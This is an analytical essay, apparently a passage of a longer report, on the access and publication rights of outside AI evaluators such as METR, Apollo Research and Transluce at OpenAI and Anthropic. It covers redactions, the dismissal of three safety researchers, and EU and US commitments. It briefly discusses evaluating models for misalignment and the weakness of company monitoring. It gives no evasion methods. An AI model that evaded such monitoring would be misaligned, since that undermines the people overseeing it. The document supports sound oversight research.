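Two of OpenAI's conditions are unusually restrictive. One is that Transluce may publish results only about released models, although it will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. The public therefore won't see findings about unreleased models, for which inside access is most useful.

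Under the other condition, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal but not what the engineer said. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also lets OpenAI control whether a good deal of true information is published.

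NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

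Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the same of the whole programme, though he welcomes it and praises the choice of assessors. METR's part looks more substantial. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding the results it produces, and it can set its own priorities within that run.

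Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this seemed much like contract work. Goodfire's reports may be useful, but they won't come from an independent critic.

### What METR managed to publish

METR's rights to publish grew during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic had even more control over a review of its August risk report, which assessed the dangers of its own models. The company could redact any part of the review or stop its publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

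Anthropic did neither, although the review was critical. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could say so, but readers couldn't examine the examples.

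The review appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but METR had written it under the old terms. The new terms applied to two reports dated 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

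The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its public risk report, Anthropic had written that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that it had plausibly exceeded that figure.

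METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is credible, since a rival could learn from details of how the company speeds up research. But the redactions are hard to describe as "narrow" when they remove most of the best evidence.

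### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was preparing its programme, it dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October 2026 and called them a response to a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

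The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

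Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher may have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. Without the messages, an outsider can't tell how serious any breach was. Abdelhamid Naceri's dismissal from Microsoft is similarly hard for outsiders to judge.

The case gives evaluators a reason to wonder whether OpenAI employees will speak to them frankly. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with METR may well stick to approved conversations, whatever the new agreements allow. The case isn't direct evidence of how OpenAI treats independent researchers. The three were employees with duties of confidentiality, and in this case OpenAI didn't sue outsiders, close their accounts or suppress their reports.

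METR's own behaviour is some evidence in the other direction. OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors just over five weeks after announcing the dismissals, so METR evidently thought the work was still worth doing. This doesn't show that METR trusted OpenAI, because an evaluator that doubts a company has more reason to want to look inside it.

### What the law and public commitments guarantee

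Independent researchers can generally send a company a report without any special right. A right to get an answer, or to publish without losing access, would be far more valuable, but there is no general right to either.

The nearest thing to legal protection for AI evaluators is in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, companies with the most capable models agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results.

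The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but it can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. That limit is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45 days, and is much better than requiring evaluators to wait for a fix that may never come.

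The code comes close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it is voluntary, and companies choose the evaluators from among those who apply. Someone who is turned down, or who finds a flaw without applying, can't rely on the code's promise.

American commitments offer outsiders less. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Accord is voluntary too, and an auditor hired by a company is a second-party evaluator, so the pledge doesn't help a researcher who emails the company with an unwelcome finding.

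California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires the state's emergency services office to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. An outsider can then report such an incident to the state if the developer doesn't reply. But the law doesn't require developers to reply to outsiders, and its protections against retaliation are for employees.

### Whether access buys silence

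Critics of embedded assessment think the evaluators have too much to lose. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

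Those ties are a weakness, and a clause about vetoes doesn't remove them. But METR published a harsh judgement of Anthropic's report when the company could have stopped it, and two weeks later suggested that Anthropic might have missed its own warning sign. An evaluator willing to sell its silence would probably not have done either. METR kept both its access and its right to disagree, while Jonathan Leitschuh had to turn down Zoom's money to keep his right to publish.

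This is good evidence that access doesn't always keep evaluators quiet, but it comes from one evaluator and one company within a few weeks. Evaluators can also hold back by not asking for something in the first place. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models for its November assessment. There may have been good practical reasons, and nothing suggests that METR was avoiding an awkward result. But while readers can learn from a report which requests a company refused, they can't learn which ones the evaluator thought it unwise to make.

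A contract also protects an evaluator's right to publish a conclusion more easily than the right to publish the evidence for it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on "opaque judgment". Other researchers can learn from METR's November assessment, for example, that METR thinks progress has doubled in speed, but they can't repeat most of the work or find a mistake in it.

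The right to describe redactions is a partial remedy. If an assessor can say that a company removed the main evidence for a claim, readers know to treat that claim with caution, and the company faces some consequence for removing it. OpenAI's assessors have secured similar rights. Transluce's pilot, which was due to begin in early December, will test this right, because Transluce has promised to list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered.
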